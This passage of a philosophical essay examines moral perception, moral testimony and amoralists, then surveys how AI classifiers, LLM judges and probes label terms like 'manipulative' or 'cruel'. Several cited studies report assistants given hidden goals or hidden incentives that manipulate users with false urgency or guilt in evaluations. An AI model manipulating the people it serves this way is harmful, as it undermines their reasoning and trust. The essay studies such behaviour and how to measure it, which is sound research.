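Ana Gantman and Jay Van Bavel (2014) used a simpler task to look for effects of morality on perception. They flashed strings of letters on a screen and asked people which were words. In three experiments, people identified moral words correctly more often than non-moral ones, but only when the words were barely visible. There was no difference when the words flashed by too fast to see or stayed long enough to read easily. Gantman and Van Bavel called the advantage for moral words the "moral pop-out effect" and suggested that moral concerns shape what people become aware of.

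Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl (2015) proposed instead that the effect is due to *semantic priming*, in which reading one word makes it easier to retrieve a related word from memory. Moral words such as "victim" and "punishment" are related in meaning, so they could prime one another. If this explains the effect, other groups of related words should pop out too. In three experiments with the same method, Firestone and Scholl found that fashion words, such as "pajamas" and "stiletto", also had an advantage. They concluded that the effect comes from memory and has nothing to do with morality.

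Gantman, Van Bavel and colleagues found the moral effect again in 2020 while recording electrical activity in the brain. The activity differed between words and non-words about 200 milliseconds after a string appeared, and between moral and non-moral words about 100 milliseconds later. They took this to mean that moral content receives priority after the first stage of visual processing but before later memory processes. The effect therefore seems repeatable, but timing alone doesn't rule out priming. To do that, we would want to compare the moral words with non-moral words that are just as closely related to one another.

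Even if moral words have a special advantage, recognising the word "victim" is very different from seeing that somebody is a victim. We might learn something from the experiments about how quickly the reader notices the word "family" in a sales message, but not whether she perceives that the message is manipulative.

### Whether cruelty is easier to observe than wrongness

The debate about moral perception is mostly about thin properties such as wrongness. Thick properties may seem better candidates for observation, because they are closer to things everyone agrees people can perceive. Jonathan Dancy, for example, says he can perceive the rudeness of a gesture.

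Thick properties also appear in everyday causal explanations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples "Honesty engenders trust" and "People are starving because of the selfishness of others". A historian might write that some prisoners rioted because their guards were cruel, and few readers would object that she had confused a moral comment with a cause. If cruelty can cause a riot, it can presumably also cause a witness to think "That's cruel", which looks like the link from moral fact to moral judgment that Harman said was missing.

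But explaining the riot by the guards' cruelty answers Harman only if cruelty is an evaluative property. On Väyrynen's view of thick words, "cruel" may be true of the guards because of something non-evaluative, perhaps that they caused great pain and didn't care. Then the pain and the indifference explain the riot, and a historian who thought prisoners deserve such treatment could give the same explanation. The encyclopedia cites Cline (2015) for the point that moral explanations look less promising if thick properties aren't evaluative.

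We might reply that the prisoners rioted because the treatment was *unjustified*, and that this is part of what made it cruel. Harman could answer as he did about the children who burn the cat. The prisoners' belief that the treatment was unjustified explains the riot equally well, and they would have rioted even if that belief had been false.

A better reply is that a property may be normative even if we can describe it in neutral terms. Perhaps causing pain with indifference is in itself something there is reason not to do. Then a normative property caused the riot and also causes witnesses to call the guards cruel. Harman's challenge has least force against someone who identifies normative properties with natural ones in this way. However, the historian who thinks the prisoners deserved their treatment can explain the riot and the witnesses' verdicts just as well without identifying the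 two. So these explanations support the claim that people detect cruelty, but they give no additional reason to think that cruelty counts against an act.

Thick properties have no advantage over wrongness in the debate about perception either. Väyrynen thinks his account in terms of habit works equally well for cruelty. Faraci points out that even if people can perceive cruelty, they could know by perception alone that acts are *wrong* only if all knowledge of wrongness rested on knowledge of thick properties, and he doubts that it does.

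### What "without inference" means

The two sides often don't mean the same thing when they say that someone made a judgement without inference.

| Philosopher | When a judgement involves no inference |
|---|---|
| Harman | The person makes it immediately, without conscious reasoning. |
| Brandom | She didn't reach it by reasoning from another judgement, though she may defend it with one. |
| McGrath | An experience prompts the belief directly. |
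| Werner | Her experience itself presents the act as wrong, and she accepts this. |
| McDowell | Nobody has to appeal to an inference to justify it. |
| Väyrynen | It doesn't come from a transition in thought based on premises, even a habitual one that she doesn't notice and couldn't put into words. |

A person who checks each message against a written definition makes an inference on any of these accounts, and so would a classifier that worked this way. The reader doesn't consciously reason, so her verdict is immediate in Harman's sense. It may still be an inference on Väyrynen's account, because she relies on what she already knows about the shop's offers.

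This may not matter to Brandom. He says that the trained physicist observes the particle, while Väyrynen says that she makes a habitual trained judgement. They could agree about everything that goes on in her mind. They would have a real disagreement only if she still went through the beginner's argument from the trail to the particle, too fast to notice. But Väyrynen doesn't insist that she does, since he allows that the transition may be more like recognising a pattern she can't describe.

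We might try to separate the two possibilities by changing the reader's beliefs. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, one of two equal lines still looks longer after we measure them. But if the reader learns that the deadline was real, she will probably stop thinking that the assistant tricked the customer about it. This suggests that her verdict isn't part of how the message looks to her. It isn't evidence against Brandom, though, because he would also expect a physicist to withdraw her report if she learned that the cloud chamber was faulty.

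Only Werner's view needs moral properties to appear in perceptual experience, though McDowell's earlier account needed something similar. On McDowell's revised account, it is enough that the reader perceives the message and can recognise manipulation, but he still can't treat her verdict as perceptual knowledge if she has to infer it. Brandom needs only that she didn't reach her report by reasoning, because otherwise it wouldn't be an observation. A reliabilist needs neither condition, since Goldman had a separate rule for inferred beliefs. Williams doesn't need them either. On his view, if the village elder had been right about Mara's night away, he could have known by inference that she was unchaste.

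## Whether knowing requires understanding and concern

A person can correctly judge that an act is cruel, whether or not she infers it, without being able to say what makes it cruel. She can also recognise cruelty without caring about it. What she lacks in each case may be something worth having that people usually acquire along with knowledge, rather than knowledge itself.

### The sorter who can't explain

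Suppose the man who gets 95 in every 100 cases of cruelty right sees a boy imitate a classmate's stammer to make the others laugh. He says that this is cruel, and it is, but he can't say why. The philosopher Alison Hills argued in 2009 that knowing that an act is wrong is different from understanding why it is wrong. On her account, someone who understands why can do several things:

- follow another person's explanation of why the act is wrong;
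- explain it in her own words;
- work out from the reasons that the act is wrong;
- do the same for similar cases, where the reasons and the verdict may be slightly different.

Understanding why an act is cruel would require the same abilities. The sorter may have some of them. If someone points out that the classmate can't help stammering, he may see at once that this matters. But he can't give the explanation himself, and he doesn't work out his verdicts from reasons he could name. So Hills can say that he knows the imitation was cruel but hardly understands why.

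Hills thinks that even knowing the reason isn't enough for understanding. A girl whose mother tells her that imitating a classmate's stammer was cruel because the classmate can't help it now knows why it was cruel. But if she can't tell whether teasing a friend about his new haircut is any different, she doesn't yet understand much.

Paulina Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, holds that moral understanding just is the ability to know right from wrong, not something separate from knowledge. She thinks Hills's list is too narrow, partly because it can't account for how much people learn from their own experience. A man who stammered at school may be no better than his sister at explaining why mockery hurts, but he may recognise it in cases that she would miss. As *Idealization in Moral Understanding* notes, Sliwa even counts a gut feeling that something is wrong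 as an instance of moral understanding. On her view, then, the sorter may understand a good deal.

One argument for distinguishing understanding from knowledge is that luck can prevent knowledge without preventing understanding. A student might pick an ethics textbook at random from a shelf where all the others are full of mistakes, work through its explanation of why mockery is cruel, and then be able to do everything on Hills's list. Perhaps she was too lucky in her choice of book to know why mockery is cruel, but she seems to understand why. Riaz (2014), in *Moral understanding and knowledge*, rejects this argument and holds that understanding why an act is wrong is simply knowing why it is wrong. Since understanding comes in degrees, Riaz could say that the girl who heard the reason from her mother understands a little.

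Neither side of this dispute has to deny that the sorter knows the imitation was cruel; they disagree about what to call the thing he lacks. In *The Object of Moral Understanding*, Dishaw suggests that both sides have concentrated too much on explaining why acts are right or wrong, and that people can also understand how a fact supports an action. The sorter may lack this kind of understanding too. If the classmate had asked for the imitation as part of a comedy sketch the two boys were rehearsing, the sorter might correctly judge that it wasn't cruel without knowing what made the difference.

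Hills thinks that this kind of understanding is part of being a good person. Altepeter's *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* quotes her as saying that a virtuous person is "her own moral compass" and doesn't merely have access to one. The sorter is hard to place in this contrast, because he doesn't ask anyone else but has to take his own reactions on trust, much as he would take a friend's advice.

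### Taking someone's word for it

People take other people's word about most things without embarrassment. If a stranger tells a tourist that the museum is on the next street, she goes there. But suppose she gives up meat only because a friend tells her that eating it is wrong, with no idea why it would be. Many people find this odd, even if the friend is usually right about moral questions. Sarah McGrath discussed this in *The puzzle of pure moral deference* (2009). The deference is "pure" because the tourist relies on her friend for the moral verdict itself and not for facts such as how farms treat animals.

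If there are moral facts and some people are better than others at finding them out, it is hard to see why relying on someone else's word about them should be odd. Hills (2013) discusses several explanations in *Moral Testimony*. There may be no moral knowledge to pass on, or people may be unable to pass it on by telling one another. Another possibility is that people can learn moral facts this way but should try to understand them for themselves, or that relying on others would damage their characters.

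The last two explanations allow that the tourist knows that eating meat is wrong. So does Robert Hopkins, whom *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* quotes as saying that nothing about knowledge in general prevents people from learning from moral testimony. He thinks some other norm may still prevent this. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers a different explanation, that deferring on a moral question seems suspicious because it usually means deferring to someone no better placed to answer it.

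McGrath's own explanation is that the tourist can't act on the reason behind the verdict. If eating meat is wrong because of what animals suffer, she can't refuse it for that reason, since she doesn't know that it is the reason. McGrath defends this explanation against two critics in *Skepticism about Pure Moral Deference*. Sliwa (2012) argues that deference seems odd only because philosophers chose their examples badly, and Williamson (2025) attributes the reaction to a parochial liking for autonomy.

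It may also be a mistake to infer that the tourist should ignore her friend. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013), a blog post replying to Hills, grants that testimony gives people knowledge at best, and never understanding. But ignoring her friend would leave the tourist with less knowledge and no more understanding.

Suppose the shop's manager asks the reader about the assistant's message, and she tells him only that it was manipulative. If she knows this and he has good reason to trust her, he can know it too. He is also better off than the tourist, because he learns roughly what was wrong with the message, which he wouldn't if she had only called it "wrong". He can stop sending it *because* it is manipulative, and that may be what makes stopping right. So McGrath's explanation gives us less reason to worry about accepting thick verdicts than thin ones.

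But the manager doesn't know which part of the message was manipulative. He might take out the invented deadline and leave in the appeal to the family. *Moral testimony* (Hills 2019) distinguishes *transmission*, in which the hearer learns something second-hand, from *propagation*, in which the teacher brings the hearer to know it first-hand. If the reader shows the manager how the message works on the customer, the manager can see for himself what is wrong with it and judge the next one. A sorter who can't explain his verdicts can't teach the manager this way. He might still train the manager by correcting him over hundreds of messages, but then the manager may also be unable to explain his own verdicts.

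### The sorter who doesn't care

A copywriter who chooses sales messages for a shop might pick out the manipulative ones faster than the reader does, because they sell best. She could explain to a trainee exactly what is unfair about an invented deadline without being bothered by the unfairness at all.

According to *motivational internalism*, someone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something must be at least somewhat motivated to do it. Many internalists make an exception for people who are depressed or otherwise not fully rational. Externalists think that moral judgements move people only because most people also want to do what is right, or care about others.

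Internalism is one of the main supports for non-cognitivism. The argument is short:

1. Moral judgements necessarily motivate the people who make them.
2. Beliefs about facts don't motivate anyone without a separate desire.
3. So moral judgements aren't beliefs about facts.

One argument holds that moral judgments motivate people to act and that beliefs alone cannot, so moral judgments are not beliefs. Since knowledge requires belief, it seems to follow that nobody has moral knowledge in the ordinary sense, although a quasi-realist can still find a use for the word "knowledge". McDowell would reject the claim that beliefs alone cannot motivate, because he thinks that seeing what a situation requires can be enough to move a kind person to act.

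The copywriter is a version of the *amoralist*, whom externalists use against the first premise. She seems to judge that the messages are unfair without being motivated at all. Hare replied that the amoralist uses moral words in *inverted commas*. When she says that a message is unfair, she means only that people call it "unfair".

This reply works best when she agrees with everybody else. Suppose she moves to a firm where everyone considers invented deadlines fair, and she tells a friend that her new colleagues are fooling themselves. She can't mean that her colleagues call the deadlines unfair. Perhaps she means that people at her old firm would. But she could disagree with those people as well, for instance by arguing that they never noticed how unfair their loyalty cards were. It is then hard to say whose opinion she is reporting.

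Michael Smith, who defends a form of internalism, compares moral words with colour words in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He imagines a woman blind from birth who has a device that lets her name the colours of things through her skin as reliably as sighted people can. Some philosophers would say that she has mastered colour words, and others that nobody can master them without having seen colours. Smith argues that her reliability doesn't settle whether she has mastered colour words, and that the amoralist's reliability doesn't settle whether he has mastered moral words. Brandom could grant her the concept of red if she knows what follows from a thing's being red, but McDowell presumably couldn't.

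Internalism is also less plausible for thick words than for "ought". On Väyrynen's view, the copywriter can call a message manipulative without disapproving of anything. But if badness is part of the word's meaning, she is judging the message to be bad in some way, and an internalist will expect that judgment to put her off at least a little.

We can criticise the copywriter without denying that she has knowledge. Sliwa (2016) argues in *Moral worth and moral knowledge* that an act has moral worth only if the agent knows that it is right and does it out of concern for doing what is right. The copywriter may meet the knowledge requirement and still deserve no credit for choosing an honest message, if she didn't choose it out of that concern.

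### Sorting by psychopathic offenders

Some real people may resemble the copywriter. Psychologists use "psychopathy" for a group of traits including a lack of empathy and guilt, superficial charm, dishonesty and poor impulse control. They usually measure it with a checklist, on which a score of 30 or more out of 40 counts as psychopathic. In a 1997 experiment by James Blair and colleagues, 18 psychopathic men showed a weaker skin response than other men to pictures of crying faces, but not to pictures of threats such as a snake. This suggests that other people's distress affected them less.

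Blair had already tested whether such people can tell moral rules from conventional ones, using a test from the psychologist Elliot Turiel. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* explains, the experimenter describes something like one child hitting another, or a child talking in class without raising her hand. Participants say whether it is wrong, whether it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, and whether it would be wrong at another school. Most children can tell the two kinds of case apart by their fourth birthday. They say hitting would be wrong whatever the teacher said, but talking would be fine if the teacher allowed it.

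In Blair's 1995 study, ten psychopathic offenders didn't distinguish hitting from talking in class as clearly as the offenders he compared them with. They tended to treat both as wrong even with permission, whereas Blair had expected them to treat both as acceptable with permission. *Psychopaths and blame* (Levy 2014) describes the usual explanation, that people without empathy can't see why a victim's suffering counts against hitting him whatever the authorities say. That would explain why someone approved of hitting when the teacher allowed it, but these offenders didn't approve of it.

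Sackris suggests in *The Disunity of Moral Judgment* that they may have wanted to seem especially moral because they were locked up in a treatment facility. He also points out that this very influential finding depended on only six men, since the other four of the ten drew the distinction as the comparison group did.

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, tested whether 109 imprisoned offenders with different degrees of psychopathy could tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention. The offenders had to choose between the two categories, which made it harder to make themselves look good by calling everything a serious wrong. Their total psychopathy scores didn't predict how well they did, but their IQ and some individual components of psychopathy did. Aharoni and his colleagues concluded that there isn't enough evidence to say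 that psychopathic people can't know what is morally wrong.

According to Sackris, every later attempt to reproduce Blair's 1995 result has failed. He also cites a 2020 review in which Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen and colleagues examined 25 years of research and concluded that psychopathic people appear "equally capable" of making moral judgements.

Research with other tests supports the same conclusion. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 27 samples with 4,376 people in all. The correlation between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement was 0.14, so differences in psychopathy accounted for only about 2% of the variation in judgement. The correlation was 0.18 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones, which suggests that the overall figure may be too high.

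The studies in this analysis didn't use Turiel's test. Most used dilemmas about whether to harm one person to save several, or asked which reasons matter most in a hard case. Saying you would push one man off a bridge to save five counted as a more psychopathic answer, but a utilitarian would say the same on principle. So even a large correlation wouldn't have shown that psychopathic people know less about right and wrong.

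Two smaller studies separate a person's judgement from what she would do or feel. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013) studied 102 French students. Those with more psychopathic traits differed in what they said they would do in a dilemma, but not in what they judged acceptable. In a follow-up experiment reported in *Anticipation of guilt for everyday moral transgressions*, 32 people judged how wrong various acts were, and their judgements were unrelated to their psychopathic traits. We would expect these results if people could sort acts correctly without caring much. But both groups were small, and students with high scores are rarely as unmoved as the copywriter.

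Other findings also point to differences in judgement. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) found that psychopathic prisoners judged accidental harm more permissible than other prisoners did. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* reports that psychopathic traits affected judgements about causing emotional distress, which the standard dilemmas don't test separately. That result matters more for "cruel" than the results about hitting do, because cruelty often consists in frightening or humiliating someone.

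### Which answers come under pressure

None of these studies asked people to apply "cruel" or "manipulative", and most of the cases were easy. A man who doesn't mind hurting people has still heard all his life that hitting is wrong. We would learn more from unfamiliar cases in which he couldn't repeat what he had heard.

Non-cognitivists who are strict internalists have the most trouble explaining this evidence. If judging an act wrong means having an attitude that motivates one to oppose it, people with little concern for others should make few such judgements. Yet many of them give the same answers as everyone else. A strict internalist can reply that they use "wrong" in inverted commas, to report what is called wrong rather than to condemn it. If they meant only "against the rules here", they should have said that hitting is fine once the teacher allows it, and many did not. But they may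 also be reporting that other people condemn hitting whatever the teacher says.

One way to test this is to ask people separately about their own standards and society's. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study in which American online workers judged either whether they themselves found an act acceptable or whether society would. The results suggested that psychopathy is associated with differences in both kinds of judgement. This is hard to reconcile with a simple inverted-commas reading, on which people with high psychopathy scores know what society condemns but have no standards of their own. It also counts against the idea that they judge just like everyone else and merely fail to care. Non-cognitivists who say only that moral judgements *normally* motivate people can accept all these findings.

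Psychopathic offenders who correctly classify a wrong and would commit it anyway look like counterexamples to McDowell's claim that people who see a situation in exactly the same way will be moved in the same way. He can reply that they know which label is correct but don't see the victim's suffering as a kind person does, and the findings about fear and distress give this reply some support. The copywriter is less of a problem for his argument against disentangling, because she understands the concerns behind "manipulative" even though she doesn't share them.

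Reliabilists can easily accept that someone knows an act is wrong without caring. But the findings about distress raise the generality problem again, because an offender may be highly reliable about hitting and stealing but unreliable about frightening people.

For Brandom, part of what a speaker has to grasp about "wrong" is whether it still applies after someone in authority has given permission, and Turiel's questions test this part. Most of the evidence suggests that psychopathic offenders can answer them. The copywriter can do more, since she can say what counts as manipulation and what customers could fairly complain about. If she also accepts that a message's being manipulative counts against sending it, Brandom can say that she knows this and is failing to act on a commitment she acknowledges. If she denies that it counts at all, she rejects part of what "manipulative" commits other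 speakers to, and it is less clear that she knows what the reader knows.

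## How AI systems classify under thick terms, and how well

A man who doesn't mind hurting people may still give the right answers about hitting and stealing, because he has heard them all his life. Similarly, engineers build classifiers to give texts the same labels that people have given them, or would give them. As with the reader of the shopping assistant's message, we can ask how often a classifier's labels are right and what they depend on. Researchers can investigate the second question more directly than they could with her, because they can copy part of a program's internal activity from its processing of one text into its processing of another and see whether the output changes.

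### Three designs

One design is a model trained on labelled examples. For "manipulative", the engineers would proceed like this:

1. Several people read each of a few thousand messages and say whether it is manipulative. The majority verdict becomes the *reference label*.
2. The program turns a message into numbers and computes from them a probability that the label applies.
3. A training procedure adjusts the program slightly to bring this probability closer to the reference label, and goes through the whole collection several times.
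4. The engineers compare the program's labels with the reference labels on messages that they kept out of the training.

For the message about the ten-minute offer, the program might compute a probability of 0.83. A shop that flags every message above 0.5 would flag it. Nobody gives the program a definition of manipulation.

The second design does use a definition. The engineers take a general language model, which has learned to continue text of all kinds, and give it written instructions together with the message. Researchers call a model in this role an *LLM judge*. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) used one to detect eight manipulative cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other people, making someone doubt her surroundings, making her doubt her own perception, false promises, pressure to conform,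 and false urgency or scarcity. The shopping assistant's message contains at least two of them.

Designers of an LLM judge need some labelled examples to measure its accuracy, even though the judge itself doesn't need thousands. Akbulut and colleagues collected 5,401 annotations from crowd workers and others on 499 replies from 271 conversations, and added more from experts and their own team. In other projects, language models also supply the reference labels. *What People Choose Not to Say* (2026), a benchmark on information manipulation in conversations, used a group of GPT-based programs to produce labels from collected evidence and had two graduate students independently label a sample of 100. A high score against such labels shows that one program agrees with another, but it shows agreement with people only to the extent that the small human check supports the labels.

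The third design is a *probe*, a simple model that predicts a category from another model's internal activity. While a language model processes a message, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. A probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and compares the total with a threshold. If the list for the assistant's message were just 2 and −1, and the weights were 0.6 and 0.8, the total would be 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × (−1) = 0.4. With a threshold of 0, the probe would output "manipulative". The weights come from training on labelled messages, as in the first design, but this training doesn't change the language model. Together the weights define a *direction* in the space of possible activity, and messages whose activity lies further along it get higher scores.

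All three have difficulty with the invented deadline. Two messages might both say only "This offer ends in ten minutes", with the statement true in one and false in the other. If only the false one is manipulative, a classifier that receives only the words will label both the same way and be right about exactly one, however well it was trained. An LLM judge could do better if the shop gave it the sales records along with the message, much as the reader needed to know about the offer.

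### How well programs recognise manipulation

People don't agree very closely about how manipulative a conversation is. In a validation study for *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), annotators rated 17 conversations from 1 to 5 and gave exactly the same rating to about 35% of them. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.61. An LLM judge was given the same instructions, and its ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.57. With so few conversations, the true correlation could be much weaker or stronger.

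The researchers also knew in which conversations the assistant had a hidden incentive, so they could check the judge's ratings without relying on anyone's opinion. The judge's average rating for pursuing such an incentive was 2.17 out of 5 in the manipulative conditions and 1.17 in the others. So it responded to the difference, although its ratings for the manipulative conversations were rather low.

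The comparison in *CogManip* (2026) is much larger, covering 1,680 dialogues. The correlation between the AI judge's scores and the human annotators' scores was 0.459, which means that the judge's scores account for about 21% of the variation in the human scores. *CogManip* calls this strong evidence for the judge's reliability and cites a p-value of about 10⁻⁸⁸, but a tiny p-value only shows that the correlation isn't zero.

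The researchers had also standardised each annotator's scores, since some people used the whole range from 0 to 120 and others only part of it, while the judge's scores mostly fell between 20 and 40. That is reasonable if the annotators merely had different scoring habits. However, it also removes disagreement about manipulation, such as that between someone who finds most of the dialogues badly manipulative and someone who finds them mostly harmless.

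Some of the mismatch between the judge and the annotators comes from disagreement among the annotators. If they differ this much, no program can agree closely with every one of them.

Akbulut and colleagues applied their judge to real conversations about public policy, the only subject on which they had validated it. The judge's output varied with the instructions they gave the model under test. The judge found at least one manipulative cue in 30.3% of replies when they had told the model to use such cues, and in 8.8% when they had given it a hidden goal but hadn't told it to use them.

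We could also check the labels against the messages' effects on people. Akbulut and colleagues measured both and found that how often a model used manipulative cues didn't consistently predict how often people changed their minds or acted. They don't conclude that the labels are wrong. On their definition, manipulation circumvents or weakens a person's ability to reason, and an attempt to do this is objectionable even if it fails.

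But the definition and the list of cues could lead to different classifications. For instance, a judge that only looked for appeals to guilt would wrongly mark the pharmacy's reminder about the insulin as manipulative. A seller could also get round someone's judgement in a way not on the list.

### Moral categories on Reddit and Twitter

More work exists on moral categories, and much of it uses *Moral Foundations Theory*, a psychological theory on which moral judgement draws on a few concerns, such as care, loyalty, authority and purity. In *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus*, Trager, Ziabari and colleagues (2022) collected 16,123 comments from 12 Reddit forums. They trained 27 undergraduates for two months and chose the five best as annotators. At least three annotators labelled each comment, and the majority label served as the reference.

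Agreement was low by one measure and medium to high by another. This can happen when a label is rare. Suppose two annotators each mark 20 of the same 1,000 comments as being about purity, and 10 of their choices match. They agree on 980 comments, or 98%. But two people who each marked 2% at random would agree on about 96%, so Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is only 0.49. A version that adjusts for how rare the label is gives 0.96. Both figures are correct, because the annotators nearly always agree that a comment isn't about purity but agree much less about which comments are.

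Trager and colleagues scored their classifiers with F1, which combines the share of a classifier's positive labels that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and has a maximum of 1. BERT, a fairly small language model that they trained on the labels, scored 0.62 for care, 0.45 for loyalty and 0.40 for authority. Llama-3-8B, a larger general model that received only instructions, scored 0.40, 0.17 and 0.20 for the same three categories. The leading models of 2026 are far more capable than Llama-3-8B, so its scores are weak evidence of how well a good LLM judge could now do.

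The annotators also had a category called "thin morality", for comments that express a moral judgement without clearly referring to any of the specific concerns. The trained classifier scored 0.39 on it, lower than on most of the thicker categories, so this more general label wasn't easier to learn.

Performance also depended on the subject. For care, the trained model scored 0.72 on forums about everyday life and 0.43 on discussions of French politics. Performance changed even more when Trager and colleagues trained a model on one website and tested it on the other, using an older collection of labelled tweets.

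| Category | Trained and tested on Reddit | Trained on Twitter, tested on Reddit | Trained and tested on Twitter | Trained on Reddit, tested on Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Loyalty | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| Authority | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Purity | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.28 |

Most of the errors on tweets were omissions. When the Reddit model labelled a tweet as being about purity, it was right 56% of the time, but it found only 18% of the tweets about purity.

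The posts in the two collections came from different years, had different lengths, and were labelled by different people. We therefore can't tell how much of the drop comes from unfamiliar wording and how much from annotators applying the terms differently. The Reddit annotators were all research assistants at one private university, and on average were more liberal and from richer families than most Americans. A classifier that matched them perfectly would apply "loyalty" and "purity" as this group does.

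### Delphi and ETHICS

Earlier researchers had been more ambitious and built programs that judged whether actions were right or wrong. The best-known is Delphi, from 2021. Its makers wanted to model *descriptive ethics*, meaning what people in fact believe about right and wrong, but the program also gave verdicts on actions that weren't in its data. Vida, Simon and Lauscher (2023), in *Values, Ethics, Morals?*, describe the resulting criticism that Delphi's judgements were normative, although nothing in its data could justify them as such. They surveyed 92 papers on morality in language technology and found that several others also went from describing moral beliefs to giving verdicts. Two thirds of the papers didn't define the moral terms they used.

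Their complaint about what a verdict means is fair, but it doesn't affect whether the verdict is correct. A program that has learned only what people say about kicking dogs may still correctly classify kicking dogs as cruel.

The ETHICS dataset, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in the same period, became a standard test. It includes one-sentence scenarios labelled "acceptable" ("I trained my enormous dog to shake hands with people") or "unacceptable" ("I smothered the crying baby in my arms"). Small models now separate such cases quite well. Liga, Yu and Magnini tested 14 models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters on 400 of these scenarios in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026). They scored each scenario by how strongly the model favoured words like "good" over words like "bad". In every model, a randomly chosen acceptable scenario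 scored higher than a randomly chosen unacceptable one at least 73% of the time, and in a typical model it did so around 90% of the time.

Few people would hesitate over these scenarios, so we can't infer from the result how well the models would classify the assistant's message. We also can't infer which features of a scenario produced the right answer.

### Right verdicts and relevant features

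Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, argue that most earlier tests were too easy because they used short stories in which nearly every detail mattered morally. They set out to test separately whether a model can identify the relevant features, weigh them, connect them with reasons, reach a coherent judgement and recognise when it needs more information. When their second experiment hid the relevant features among irrelevant ones, several models did significantly worse than people at identifying what mattered, reversing the result of the first experiment.

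A year later, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, reached a more hopeful conclusion with a different test. It compares a model with itself:

1. The model lists the morally relevant features of a short case.
2. The researchers add something that shouldn't matter, such as irrelevant details, an unrelated chat, or one of 30 short emotional stories that come from *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026).
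3. The model lists the features again.
4. A fixed program converts both lists into numbers and measures how similar they are in meaning.

In our example, the model should mention the invented deadline and the appeal to the family whether or not the description also includes the colour of the customer's sofa. Across 1,000 cases and eight models, adding such details often changed how many features a model listed, but the similarity between the lists' contents stayed above the threshold the researchers had set.

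As with the pairs of messages that differed only in the shop's name, nobody has to decide which answer is correct. The researchers write that using one language model to grade another's moral sensitivity would amount to "having the students mark each other's homework". But a model that always lists the same wrong features would pass their test. They answer that earlier comparisons with people had already shown that models do well on the plain cases, so the new test only needs to show that noise doesn't make them do worse. That answer depends on how good the earlier comparisons were. The researchers also chose the cases with the strongest moral vocabulary, so the test covered only clear cases. And a measure of overall similarity may miss a small change that matters a great deal, such as "the deadline was real" in place of "the deadline was false".

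The two results are compatible, because a model can give much the same list with and without the noise and still leave out something most people would mention.

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that act on a user's behalf and reaches a much less favourable conclusion. It requires that verdicts stay the same when only punctuation, wording or the names of software tools change, and that they move steadily in one direction when only the amount of harm increases. For example, a model that objects to one false deadline from the shopping assistant shouldn't become more lenient when there are three.

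The paper combines four such properties in a geometric mean, so that three high scores can't make up for a low one. Scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.7 but a geometric mean of 0.52. The paper also reports that *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, could by itself change the rate of violations by up to 48 percentage points. A reliability figure for such a model therefore describes the model at particular settings.

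*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats failures of this kind as evidence against robust moral competence, even where a model's answers look appropriate. That seems right if the claim is only about robust competence. A person's verdicts also vary with her mood and with how a question is worded, and we don't usually infer that she can't recognise cruelty at all.

### Directions for six moral foundations

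Probes can also show what a model distinguishes. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained a separate probe for each of six moral foundations on the OLMo family of open models. For each foundation he used 40 pairs of sentences, one with moral content and one neutral, similar in length, structure and topic. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote the pairs from handwritten examples, and automatic checks removed bad ones. The reference label was the foundation a sentence was meant to illustrate, and no panel of people voted on it.

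In the smallest model, every probe reached 100% accuracy in at least one layer, but with only 16 test sentences per foundation, a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy of about 79%. Reblitz-Richardson puts more weight on how the probes' directions relate to one another. He measures this with the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The six directions would nearly coincide if the model only registered that a text was about morality, and they would be at right angles if it represented the foundations as unrelated topics.

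The average cosine was 0.26, an angle of about 75 degrees, so the directions are clearly distinct but share something. To check whether any six probes would overlap this much, he built six more in the same way for non-moral properties such as tense, topic and sentiment. Their average cosine was 0.013. He also showed that the choice of comparison sentences could easily have misled him. When he compared the non-moral sentences with a single common pool of neutral ones, the average rose to 0.53, because all six probes had then partly learned to detect the pool.

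The shared part may still not be specifically moral. Moral sentences tend to be emotionally charged, and of Reblitz-Richardson's six control properties, only sentiment is close to emotional charge. A better control would use several kinds of emotional but non-moral text, and he says he didn't run one. He also warns that a probe shows what someone can read off a model's activity, not what the model uses to produce its answers.

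On longer, story-like texts, most of his probes still scored the moral text of a pair above its neutral partner, in over 95% of pairs for every foundation. But the thresholds no longer worked, and the labels for authority and loyalty were close to chance. Suppose a probe with a threshold of 0 gives manipulative short sales messages a score of about 0.3 and honest ones about −0.3. If all scores are 0.5 lower on long chats, the manipulative ones get −0.2 and the honest ones −0.8. The probe still ranks the chats correctly but labels them all honest. Someone who looked only at the labels would conclude that the probe couldn't recognise manipulation in chats, when it only needed a new threshold.

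### One mechanism for theft, rudeness and bad luck

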